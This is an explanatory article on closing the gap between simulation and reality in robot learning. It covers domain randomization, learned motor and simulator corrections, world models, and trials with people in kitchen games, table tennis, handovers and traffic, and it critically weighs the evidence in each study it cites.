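Most robotic hands report motor current but not torque, so they need a different kind of measurement. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, Dong and colleagues (2025) calibrated a five-fingered hand by applying a range of forces to each fingertip, both on the real hand and in simulation. Force was nearly proportional to current on the real hand and to torque in the simulator. They therefore divided current and torque by their respective maximums, so that the policy received a number from 0 to 1 with the same meaning in both settings. They calibrated each joint once, although gear wear would change the relationship between current and force.

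The most accurate simulator parameters do not always produce the best control. Aljalbout and colleagues describe an experiment on controllers that use a simulator to plan ahead, in which choosing parameters for the resulting performance worked better than choosing the most likely values.

Fitting also cannot add what the simulator leaves out. Many simulators build an object's collision shape from a few convex pieces, which fill in the hole of a drawer handle, so a simulated finger cannot pass through it whatever the friction coefficient. In *Real-IKEA*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) modelled 83 real IKEA handles and knobs with hundreds of convex pieces each, and combined them with cabinets into 1,079 configurations. They then compared ways of opening simulated drawers with a two-fingered gripper as the resistance to pulling increased.

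| Handle | Method | Low resistance | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knob | Programmed straight pull | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Knob | Person controlling the gripper | 100% | 79% | 38% |
| Finger-pull handle | Programmed straight pull | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Finger-pull handle | Person controlling the gripper | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Handle attached at two points | Programmed straight pull | 100% | 21% | 0% |
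| Handle attached at two points | Person controlling the gripper | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The straight pull relied on friction and failed once the drawer's resistance exceeded what the grip could hold. GraspGen, a neural network that chooses grasps, did little better, succeeding at most 11% of the time at high resistance. A person could put a gripper finger through the handle attached at two points, so the pull no longer depended on friction. Knobs have less to hook onto, and at high resistance the person usually opened drawers with knobs only partway.

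Xu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a policy to open simulated drawers. With detailed shapes, the policy learned to hook a finger through the handle, while with simplified shapes it learned to pull by friction. The evidence for the hooking is a set of images. The experiment shows that accurate shapes make better strategies available during training. Xu and colleagues take it as definitive proof that physical accuracy makes robots robust, but it doesn't show how often those strategies would open a real drawer.

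### Training across a range of conditions

Domain randomization accepts that some values are unknown. Each practice run uses different settings $\xi$, drawn from a distribution $p$ that engineers choose, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

Parallel simulation suits this method well, because each simulated robot can practise under different conditions. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal, varying the ground's friction and pushing the robots at random. On one GPU, training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty minutes for uneven terrain. Later work has extended this fast training to humanoids and cut the time for one walking benchmark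 to under a minute.

With randomization, there may be no single action that works across the whole range of simulated conditions. Suppose the policy for the two-finger gripper must use one grip force for all friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.9. To hold the 0.5 kg object, each finger must press with 8.2 N on the most slippery surface but only 2.7 N on the least slippery. If the object is crushed at 6 N, no fixed grip works over the whole range. A grip just below 6 N holds the object only at coefficients above about 0.41. If the simulator draws all values equally often, this grip succeeds in 82% of practice runs, so training for the highest average reward may produce a policy that uses it.

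A robot that senses slip can start gently and tighten its grip only if the object moves. At a friction coefficient of 0.6, it would need a grip force of about 4.1 N. Below 0.41, tightening does not help, because the object is crushed before it stops slipping. The robot then has to detect the slip and hold the object differently, such as by supporting it from below.

OpenAI tested randomization on a robotic hand that turned a block to requested orientations. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports that the real hand completed a median of 13 turns in a row after training with all the randomizations, and a median of 0 after training with none. With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice to perform as well in simulation as it did after three years without it. At the five simulated hours per second that Isaac Lab reached on a grasping task, the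 extra 97 years would take about two days, though a hand with many contacts would probably simulate more slowly.

In 2019, OpenAI used the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The training software widened the range of each setting as the policy became more successful, so engineers did not have to choose the final ranges in advance. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and easier ones in 60%. Other teams have since transferred cube-turning policies to different hands, often adding touch sensors.

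Randomization covers only the variation that engineers include. The box-flipping policies, for example, were trained with varied friction but never with a soft box. Randomization can also make a robot unnecessarily cautious. Engineers can instead limit the robot to slow movements, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that errors in the simulated motors and contacts then matter less. However, the robot then moves slowly even where the simulator is accurate.

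### Neural models of motors

Some motors are hard to describe with a few parameters. ANYmal's joints contain springs, and the torque they produce depends on what the motor has done over the previous few hundredths of a second. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from the real joints to predict this torque from recent position errors and speeds. They used the network in place of a motor formula in the simulator. With the resulting policies, the robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record, and could stand up after a fall. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the motor model, because earlier controllers also differed in other ways.

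Rudin and colleagues used such a network for ANYmal, and simulation frameworks now offer it as a standard option. But training it requires torque sensors, which most commercial robots lack. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (Fey, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called the Unsupervised Actuator Net, which needs only the joint angles and speeds that robots already measure.

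They tested it on a 6.8 kg arm carried by a four-legged robot. The arm's gears, called harmonic drives, have friction that varies nonlinearly, and they respond late. At every 5-millisecond simulation step, the network receives the last 20 position and speed errors of a joint and adds a correction to its torque. No recording contains the right correction, so the team trained the network by reinforcement learning to solve

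$$\min_{\pi}\ \big\| f_{\text{real}}(s,\tau) - f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\ \tau+\pi(e)\big)\big\|$$

Here $f_{\text{real}}$ and $f_{\text{sim}}$ give the next states of the real and simulated joints, $\tau$ is the original torque, $e$ is the recent errors and $\pi(e)$ is the correction. The reward was higher the more closely the simulated joint followed the real one over 20 seconds of recorded commands.

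The team recorded only about ten minutes of motion from the six arm joints. They drove each joint separately for about 50 seconds with waves of different sizes and frequencies, then moved all the joints randomly for about five minutes. The team used one network for all six joints, which gave it examples under different loads because joints near the base carry more of the arm's weight.

The team then trained policies to throw a ball as far as possible, with the arm on a fixed base so that the robot could not fall over. Simulated and real distances matched more closely when the team used the new network than when it used the standard methods in the comparison, and the real throws went further. Throwing is a demanding test because a policy rewarded only for distance will learn to use any simulated torque that the real motors cannot produce.

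The arm also needed physical reinforcement, which a better motor model does not provide. During development, two of its links failed under the fast movements and a third bent slightly. The team added extra supports and an aluminium tube, then updated the simulated masses. They also had to add a power limit to the simulator because the real arm would otherwise switch itself into a protective mode.

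The research institute IAIFI says in a summary of Fey and colleagues' work that it is unclear whether the network would stay accurate on other hardware or after wear. *Contact-UAN* (2026) applies unsupervised actuator networks to humanoids.

### Learned corrections to the whole simulator

A neural network can also correct errors that do not come from the motors. It can change the simulator's prediction or the command that goes into it:

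$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t) + g(s_t,a_t)
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\ a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

In the first formula, $g$ might account for air resistance that the equations leave out. In the second, $\Delta$ changes a command so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did. Researchers have used such corrections for friction, contact, soft robots and the aerodynamics of fast drones.

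The best-known result came from drone racing. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in an ordinary simulator and flew it on the real track. They then modeled the errors in the predicted motion and in the drone's estimates of its own position, added these models to the simulator and continued training. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. However, it depended on the surroundings looking much as they had during data collection, and it had not learned to recover from a crash. Later teams have trained racing policies that rely on camera images, using the simulator's exact positions to speed up learning.

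For ASAP, a 2025 method, researchers at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University trained a policy in simulation to make a Unitree G1 humanoid robot imitate human movements, then recorded the real robot attempting them. They trained a network to adjust the simulated robot's commands until its movements matched the recordings, and used that network to improve the policy.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ASAP reduced the errors between simulated and real movements by about 53% compared with existing methods, and the robot jumped forward more than a metre. But its motors often overheated, and two robots were damaged while the team collected data.

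Any method that learns from errors on hardware risks such damage, because the robot has to perform the movements that need correcting. A recording of slow walking contains little information about landing after a jump, so the robot has to jump, often with a policy that does not yet work properly. Heat-aware training could help the motors last longer, but if it made the jumps gentler, the recordings would contain less of the movement that needs correcting. More computing power lets researchers train a larger correction network, but it does not make recording the data safer.

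### Policies that infer conditions from recent history

A policy can estimate the current conditions and adapt to them, instead of using one cautious behaviour for every surface. For instance, if an object slips while each finger presses with 4 N, its friction coefficient must be below about 0.61.

A method called rapid motor adaptation trains this ability in simulation, where the true friction and load are known. One network compresses these values into a short list of numbers, which the walking policy learns to use. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from recent movements and commands, because the real robot cannot measure friction directly. CoRMA, which kept more of its simulated success on the real assembly tasks than FORGE did, also uses recent history.

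Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*, applied the idea to differences between robots. They trained one policy on five simulated arms weighing from 4.5 to 33.5 kg, then tested it on four others. The policy's network learned to predict what would happen next as well as to choose commands, so it had to represent how the current arm responds.

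It succeeded in 89% of trials on unfamiliar simulated arms whose dynamics differed from those in training. A diffusion policy, another kind of neural network, reached 66%. The most informative comparison is with a Transformer that received the same length of history but did not learn to predict. The paper gives the Transformer's success rate as 82% in the abstract and 73% in the introduction, so the size of the advantage over it is uncertain.

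The team also ran the policy on a real KUKA arm. However, their simulator pulls the gripper towards each commanded position without calculating motor torques, so the 89% is weak evidence of how well the policy would handle gear friction or a weak motor.

A policy can infer only what its sensors detect. Dong and colleagues tested this by training several policies entirely in simulation and running each ten times on their real robot hand. The hand had to turn a cube repeatedly by 90 degrees without dropping it. Each fingertip had 120 touch sensors, and a sensor inside the cube measured its orientation.

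| Information available to the policy | Average number of turns in a row |
|---|---|
| Position and force of contacts, cube orientation | 25.1 |
| The same without contact force | 13.2 |
| The same without cube orientation | 11.2 |
| Cube orientation without touch | 1.1 |

Attempts with the full set of sensors ranged from 8 to 55 turns, but even the worst achieved far more turns than any attempt without touch. The simple touch simulation calculated how far each sensor had sunk into the cube and treated the rubber as a spring, leaving out sideways forces. The policies trained with varied friction and with motors whose slack, strength and top speed changed from episode to episode. Dong and colleagues credit much of the successful transfer to these varied motors, but their ablations changed only the sensor inputs and the rewards, so they did not measure how much the motor model contributed.

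Sensing also takes time. A robot hand can tighten its grip after a small slip, but a policy that detects a jam only after the part has bent cannot prevent the damage. The policy also needs training in similar conditions, because a network trained only on dry surfaces may misinterpret the first signs of a wet one.

### Mixing real and simulated training data

Robots that learn by imitation can use simulated and real demonstrations together. The simplest approach is to record complete tasks in both settings and mix the recordings. In *SARI*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead used simulation for the movement towards an object and real recordings for the contact. They reasoned that reaching must be practised at many positions, but small errors in the simulated physics do little harm. Pressing a lamp's button, in their view, requires accurate physics but is much the same wherever the lamp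 stands.

The main test was switching on a lamp that could stand in six places. The team recorded real demonstrations at only two of them, and all the training examples for the other four came from simulation. All methods started from the same pretrained model and used the same amount of computing for further training.

| Training data | Real recording time | Reached lamp in new places | Switched it on in familiar places | Switched it on in new places |
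|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete simulated demonstrations | none | 40/40 | 0/20 | 0/40 |
| Complete real demonstrations | 28 min | 10/40 | 10/20 | 0/40 |
| Both kinds of complete demonstration | 28 min | 10/40 | 11/20 | 0/40 |
| Simulated approach, real contact | 18 min | 40/40 | 10/20 | 11/40 |

The policy trained only in simulation always found the lamp but never switched it on. The simulation modelled the switch as an idealized on-off contact, so a better model of the button might have improved this result. The policies trained on complete real demonstrations often moved towards a familiar place even when the lamp stood elsewhere. Adding complete simulated demonstrations did not correct this, even though those demonstrations covered all six places.

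Splitting the task helped, but the robot still succeeded in only 11 of 40 trials (27.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 16% to 43%, compared with 0% to 9% for each of the other methods. Both the 27.5% success rate and the 34.3% saving in recording time come from the lamp task alone, although the abstract presents them as results across five tasks. On the other four tasks, the new method succeeded in new places in 25% of trials with a drawer, 44% with a tissue, 75% with a larger button and 81% with a book. The team ran only 16 such trials per task and did not test the competing methods on them.

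The result also depended on details that have little to do with contact. Crude rendering without colour correction lowered overall success on the lamp from 35% to 8%, and missing pieces of background lowered it to 18%. The team had to manually reconstruct the scene, calibrate the cameras and choose the position at which contact would begin. The 18 minutes do not include this work, which for a single task could easily take longer than the ten minutes saved.

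### Simulators learned from video

A neural network trained on video can replace the simulator. This network, called a world model, receives recent camera images and a robot's next commands and generates the images that should follow. A policy can then practise in the generated video. Nobody has to write contact equations or measure friction coefficients, but the training recordings must include the robot's commands for the model to learn their effects.

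In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model that generates video on about 95,000 recorded movements of a robot arm. They let an existing policy attempt unfamiliar instructions in the generated video, then used the successful attempts as new training examples. Average success on the real robot rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. The original policy already had the basic movements but often failed to apply them to the right object, so the result is weaker evidence that practice in the model would teach a robot a new skill in which forces matter.

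Images often lack the information needed to predict contact. In the gripper example, objects with friction coefficients of 0.35 and 0.5 can look identical before the lift, but at 6 N per finger the gripper holds only the second. Even a perfect video model could only assign each outcome the right probability. A model trained mostly on recordings of successful grasps may generate success too often. Adding touch or force readings would help, but most existing video does not include them.

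Generating the images also takes a lot of computing. SARI tested NVIDIA's Cosmos, a large video model, to make its simulated images look more realistic. Cosmos filled gaps in the scene, but processing a whole set of demonstrations took so much computing that rebuilding the scene was more efficient. This should become less of a problem as computing gets cheaper, but more computing cannot recover a force that nobody recorded.

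### How far the results carry

An ablation measures what a component contributes within one system. In another test, Dong and colleagues gave their policy the cube's orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, instead of their usual six. The hand averaged 2.9 turns, compared with 11.2 when the policy received no orientation. The four-number format probably made training harder, because two different sets of numbers describe every orientation. Both formats contain the same information, so the result does not mean that including orientation is harmful.

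The contributions of the two components also overlap. The average fell by 11.9 turns without the contact force, by 12.9 when the team stopped weighting the contact positions by force, and by 17.6 with both changes, which is less than the sum of the separate drops, 24.8. Adding up separate ablations would therefore overstate the components' combined contribution here, and could understate it in other systems.

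Ten trials with one trained policy also don't measure how much a second training run would differ. Reinforcement learning starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same settings can produce policies of different quality. Fey and colleagues tested one arm, and the lamp results come from one table. A method that helps with harmonic drives may help little on a robot with simpler motors, and a touch sensor that is essential for turning a cube may be unnecessary for pushing a box. To find out how widely a method works, other teams would have to repeat the comparison on different robots, with several training runs for each version.

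### Measurements or computing power

The methods differ in what they require when engineers turn to a new robot or task.

| Method | New real-world work | What more computing power improves |
|---|---|---|
| System identification | Measurements of each robot type and important objects, repeated after wear | Speed of fitting |
| Domain randomization | Little beyond checking that the ranges are realistic | Range of conditions in training |
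| Neural motor models | Recordings of each type of motor, about ten minutes for Fey's arm | Size and accuracy of the network |
| Learned simulator corrections | Recordings of the robot attempting the relevant movements | Speed of training and retraining |
| Inference from history | Little if conditions resemble those in training | Variety of simulated robots and surfaces |
| Mixed training data | Real demonstrations of contact and a model of the scene | Number of simulated approaches |
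| Video simulators | Recorded robot movements, including unfamiliar kinds of contact | Image quality and length of predictions |

Domain randomization and inference from history benefit most directly from cheaper computing. They work best together, because a policy trained on many surfaces can learn to distinguish them. This combination probably explains much of the success of walking robots, which can recover from a small slip on the next step. It works less well if the simulator leaves out something important, such as the hole in a handle, or if the first mistake ends the task.

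Most of the other methods need measurements from real robots, but often not many. All users of one type of robot can share a motor model until wear makes their machines differ.

Measurements for each task are harder to share. The lamp task used 18 minutes of real demonstrations. At that rate, a thousand tasks would require about 300 hours, much less than the 10,000 hours or more used to train leading robot models. But the policy trained on those 18 minutes usually failed when the lamp was in a new place, so a reliable policy might need far more demonstrations.

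## Trials with people in the loop

A person who has met a robot before may treat it differently the next time, unlike a lamp's button, which responds in much the same way to every push. Simulated people have preset movements and basic reactions that do not capture this change, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit them. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot can learn to drive straight at them.

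### A pedestrian deciding whether to cross

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb while a driverless vehicle approaches. The gap $g$ is the number of seconds until the vehicle reaches the crossing point. A logistic rule, with values chosen here for illustration, gives the chance that the pedestrian steps out:

$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3(g-4)}}$$

At a gap of 4 seconds, the pedestrian is equally likely to cross or wait. With a steepness of 3 per second, the chance of crossing rises from 18% at 3.5 seconds to 82% at 4.5. A vehicle 40 metres away leaves a gap of 3.5 seconds at 11.4 metres per second and 4.5 seconds at 8.9. If the simulator uses one of these speeds when the vehicle is travelling at the other, it predicts the opposite of what the pedestrian will probably do. A one-second error in the gap would hardly matter at 8 seconds, when almost everyone crosses.

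People also differ. Suppose half of all pedestrians have a threshold of 3 seconds and the other half have a threshold of 5. At a gap of 4 seconds, the bold ones cross 95% of the time and the cautious ones 5%, for an average of 50%. A simulator fitted to that average would give every pedestrian a 50% chance of crossing, so a vehicle trained in it would get no practice at telling bold pedestrians from cautious ones.

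The hardest problem is that the thresholds can change. If pedestrians learn that driverless vehicles always brake for them, their threshold might drop from 4 seconds to 3. The chance of crossing at a gap of 3.5 seconds would then rise from 18% to 82%. An estimate based on recordings from before the vehicles arrived would still be 18%, and adding more such recordings would narrow its margin of error without correcting it.

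### Partners in a simulated kitchen

The human part of the problem is easiest to study on a screen, where the physics is the same in training and testing. Carroll, Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and plate and deliver it. They earn points together for every soup.

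Some of the software players, or agents, learned by self-play, each practising with a copy of itself. Others practised with a model of a person. To build this model, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a neural network on half of the recordings to predict a player's next move, and used the other half to build a second model for testing.

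The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but did far worse with the test model. Sixty people then played online, each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agents that had practised with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better self-play agent in the other two.

The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, one agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

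Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at Go and several video games. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent assumes that its opponent will make the best move and expects 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent assumes the same of its partner and expects 8 points, but gets only 1 if the partner does something else. A partner's mistakes, unlike an opponent's, lower the agent's score, especially if the agent has planned on perfect play.

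Agents trained with a human model had a smaller advantage over self-play agents when paired with real people than when paired with the test model, probably because the people adapted. In a cramped kitchen, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when somebody was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. A good score in such a trial can therefore be partly due to the person adapting to the machine. The human model could not adapt like this, so the agents trained with it never learned to make use of a partner's adaptation.

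Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for their result. The human model was less predictable than a self-play agent, so practising with it might have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety alone can help a good deal. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on a range of computer-generated conventions, or habits of play, and tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. One agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner did. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a single kitchen and the p-value was 0.045.

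*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains agents with varied partners in varied kitchens. In its user study, 73 people played with agents from six training methods in random order. The paper reports that the combined method worked better than the existing ones. This is domain randomization applied to people, and it needs computing power instead of recordings. If it also worked for robots, part of the problem would shrink as computing got cheaper. But a player in this game has only six possible actions and cannot get hurt, so a computer can cover players' possible habits much more fully than those of people on a street.

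### Learning from each round of table tennis

Table tennis adds real motors, a real ball and a person who reacts within a fraction of a second. It also presents a circular problem, because researchers need a robot that can already play before they can record how people play with it.

*i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues at Google, 2022) got around this by starting with a crude model of each player and improving it in rounds. The robot, an industrial arm on rails, had to keep a friendly rally going. Each player first hit balls across the table without the robot taking part. The team reduced these recordings to 16 numbers, mostly the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position and velocity, and trained a policy in simulation on balls drawn from those ranges. They then trained the policy further with the player on the real table, added the new balls to the recordings,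 updated the ranges and returned to the simulator.

Five amateurs took part, four of whom had co-written the paper, and the rallies averaged 22 hits. The team compared the method with policies that had the same amount of real practice but only one round of simulation. With the team's method, rallies were about 70% longer for beginners and 175% longer for intermediate players. The one-round policies worked much better for the one advanced player, which reduced the gain across all rallies to about 9%. The team could not fully explain this exception, but the player may have answered fast balls with even faster topspin, which the simulation left out.

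In a further test, the team trained new policies in simulation on a late version of each player's model and gave them only 35% of the real-world practice. For beginners and intermediate players, these policies did about as well as those trained through every round, so most of the benefit of the rounds seems to have come from a better model of the player. With a new player, the policies trained in rounds kept about 70% of their rally length, compared with 30% for the simpler method.

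Google's next robot, described in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024), played competitively. The team stopped drawing each ball's speed, angle and spin from ranges, because that produces combinations people rarely hit. They trained the robot on recorded balls instead, with small random changes. The collection began with about 2,600 balls, mainly from 40 minutes of people playing each other, and grew to about 14,200 over three months, during which the team completed seven rounds of training and play with more than 50 opponents. The robot was still improving after the last round.

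The simulator turned this modest amount of data into far more, training each basic policy for about 2.4 billion simulated time steps. More computing power could have shortened the training between rounds, but the human opponents would still have played at the same speed.

The robot then played 29 people it had not played before and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but none of the advanced ones. The robot could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could win a point directly from the serve.

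The policy consisted of separate skills, such as a fast backhand. For each skill, the paper gives the share of shots that landed on the opponent's side. The last row below is an average weighted by how often the robot used each skill in the matches.

| Skill | Shots in matches | Landed in simulation | Landed in matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand to the left (most-used version) | 118 | 66% | 62% |
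| Fast forehand to the right | 87 | 73% | 33% |
| Fast backhand | 349 | 70% | 41% |
| Backhand to the right | 146 | 69% | 32% |
| All 13 rally skills | 1,186 | 67% | 43% |

Errors in the simulated physics explain only part of the difference of 24 percentage points. D'Ambrosio and colleagues point out that competitive players sent more difficult balls than the simulation did, including more with underspin, the backward rotation that makes a ball drop off the racket. To separate the two causes, researchers could replay the match balls in the simulator and count how many the policy returns.

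Underspin shows how the two causes can reinforce each other. The simulated racket rubber needed different settings for topspin and underspin, and the real robot's return rate dropped to 50% with some underspin and quickly to zero with more. Only about 9% of the recorded rally balls had underspin, so the weakness had a limited effect on the average score in training. Skilled opponents, who look for weaknesses, found this one by the second or third game and could then use it whenever they liked. Players who mentioned underspin in the questionnaires were more likely to have won, although they were also better players to begin with.

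The robot adapted too. After every shot, it updated a score for the skill it had just used and chose successful skills more often. It won every first game against beginners and intermediate players, did worse in the second and improved in the third. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that people needed a game to get used to the robot, and that the robot then learned from how they played, but this remains a guess because each person played only three games.

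### Professional opponents and humanoid players

Robots have since become much better at table tennis. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, reports that in April 2025 Sony's robot Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists results against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five.

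*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) gives the score as eight out of nine. Sony's list has one player on two dates, which probably explains the difference. Ace won all its matches against Hirano but only a third of those against another player, so "beating" an opponent does not always mean the same thing. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without external umpires.

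Playing people was essential to this progress. Sony added shots from the 2025 matches and from later sessions with professionals to the training data, and used the new recordings to improve its models of the ball's flight and bounce. Sony AI describes the process as iterative, because Ace has to play stronger people to learn how they play. Sony also enlarged the neural networks, fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kg from the robot's base and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from playing people.

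All eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time, so they had less chance than regular opponents to find its weaknesses. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's emotions, but with a robot "I can't engage in that kind of mind game." The only player with two sessions won a quarter of her matches in February and none in March. Her results don't suggest that she had found the robot's weaknesses, although Sony may have changed the software between the sessions.

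Humanoids are at an earlier stage. The system in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 thrown balls and kept up a 106-shot rally with a person. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) used self-play between two simulated robots to teach a Unitree G1 to choose where to place the ball. The G1 then won three games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9.

This success fits Carroll's argument that self-play suits competition better than cooperation. The player's score rose, possibly because he or she was learning, but three games are too few to tell. The robot could not learn much about its opponent, because its policy keeps no lasting record of how that person plays. Cameras around the room tracked the ball and the player, which made them much easier to perceive.

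### Handing an object to a person

In a handover, the robot has to let go when the person has a firm hold. If it lets go too early, the object falls, and if it holds on too long, the person has to tug. *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* (2026) tested this with ten people and a two-armed robot that held out a package. The robot was supposed to release the package in half the trials, when the person pulled, and hold on in the other half.

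Each person did ten trials with each of three policies, which succeeded 93%, 54% and 82% of the time. The second policy did only slightly better than a robot that always let go, which would have scored 50% because half the trials called for a release.

The 100 trials per policy are also worth less than 100 trials with different people. One participant may pull gently every time and another may always yank, so trials with the same person tend to turn out alike. Statisticians correct for this with

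$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials, $m$ the number per person and $\rho$ how similar the results from one person are, from 0 to 1. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 100 trials would carry as much information about people in general as 36 trials with 36 people. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026) describes a study in which 12 people each received five objects, such as a mug and a hammer, from a legged robot with an arm. Under the same assumption, its 60 handovers per method would count as 33.

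People can also make a robot look better than it did in simulation. *R2HandoverSim* (2026) compared four handover methods in a simulator and with real people.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% |

The fourth method, Contact-Handover, did worse with people than in simulation. The other three did better, even though the real objects' weight caused more drops. A likely reason is that a real receiver turns the wrist or reaches a little further to rescue a clumsy handover, which the simulated receivers could not do. However, the percentages from the real trials are consistent with 30 trials per method. If that was the number, the largest gain amounts to two or three trials, which could be chance.

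The method that did best in simulation was still the best in the trial, as with Hickok's digital twin of the cheap arm. People's ability to adapt lowered the robot's success rate in table tennis but probably raised it here. An engineer who does not know whether people will help or compete with the robot cannot tell whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates the robot's success rate.

### From volunteers to traffic

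Laboratory trials are well suited to comparing methods, because every participant can face the same robot under the same rules, with the policies run in random order and without knowing which one is running. They provide little evidence about rare behaviour or habits that take months to form. Volunteers have also agreed to take part and usually know that someone is monitoring their safety, whereas a driverless car on a street meets unbriefed children, cyclists and people looking at their phones.

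Engineers can test a driverless car's software against recorded traffic, in which every other road user repeats what they did during the recording. This is a good test of whether the software detects pedestrians and predicts where they will go. It becomes misleading once the car behaves differently from the vehicle that made the recording. If the car brakes where the original driver kept going, the recorded car behind will not slow down and will run into it. The simulator then reports a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

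Simulated road users that react can avoid this problem, but somebody has to check that they react realistically. A common approach is to start the simulation from a recorded scene, run it many times and see how probable the real behaviour was among the simulated results. The average score over $N$ scenes is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{\text{sim}}(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is what the real road user did in scene $i$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the probability that the simulator gave it. Scores closer to zero are better. Because people move continuously, the comparison usually covers features such as speed, acceleration and distance from other road users.

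This score is highest when simulated pedestrians vary as much as real ones. Suppose 82% of real pedestrians cross at a gap of 4.5 seconds. A simulator that gives crossing a probability of 82% scores −0.47 on average, while one that gives it 99% scores −0.84, even though both treat crossing as the more likely choice. In the overconfident simulator, the car would hardly ever encounter a pedestrian who waits.

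Even a high score shows only that the simulator matches the recorded traffic. In the earlier example, the threshold fell from 4 seconds to 3 after pedestrians got used to driverless vehicles. The simulator that best matched the old recordings would then give an 18% chance to an event that happens 82% of the time. Testing it on more old recordings would not reveal the error.

Records from driverless fleets include these changes, as well as encounters that nobody thought to simulate. They also cover enough distance to limit estimates of how often rare events happen. If a certain kind of collision happens at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$. After 10 million kilometres without such a collision, engineers can be 95% confident that it happens less than once every 3.3 million kilometres. This assumes that the software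 and surroundings stay the same, so a software update or a move to a new city weakens the conclusion.

A falling collision rate does not by itself prove that a fleet of self-driving cars has learned from experience, because the operator may have improved the sensors or chosen easier streets, and local people may have learned how the cars behave. Running the old and new software through the same reconstructed encounters would show whether the new version handles them better. Engineers can also vary the pedestrian's speed or hesitation thousands of times in a reconstruction, which would be impossible and dangerous on a real street. Trials with kitchen games and table tennis cannot show how large any of these effects are in traffic, where people are more varied and mistakes can be fatal.

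## Tests across many rooms, objects and sites

Streets differ in surfaces, lighting and weather, and homes and workplaces vary just as much. A robot that learned to clear the table in one kitchen may fail in another because the room is darker, the sink is on the other side, the table is wet or the mugs have no handles.

If places vary in lighting, layout, surface, clutter, type of object and weather, with five variants of each, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, and 32 training sites cover at most about 0.2% of them. A policy doesn't need to train on every combination if it can handle a crowded table in dim light after training on dim light in one room and a crowded table in another. Researchers can only find out whether it can by testing it somewhere new.

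### Holding out whole rooms

If researchers record a robot in 20 kitchens, shuffle the recordings and set aside a tenth for testing, the test recordings still come from the same 20 kitchens as the training data. To measure how a policy does in a new kitchen, they have to keep some kitchens out of the training data. The same applies to objects. A new bowl is an easy test for a policy trained on other bowls, while a new class of object is harder. According to Understanding AI (2026), the robotics company Galbot had to retrain its robot for every new item at one Chinese warehouse.

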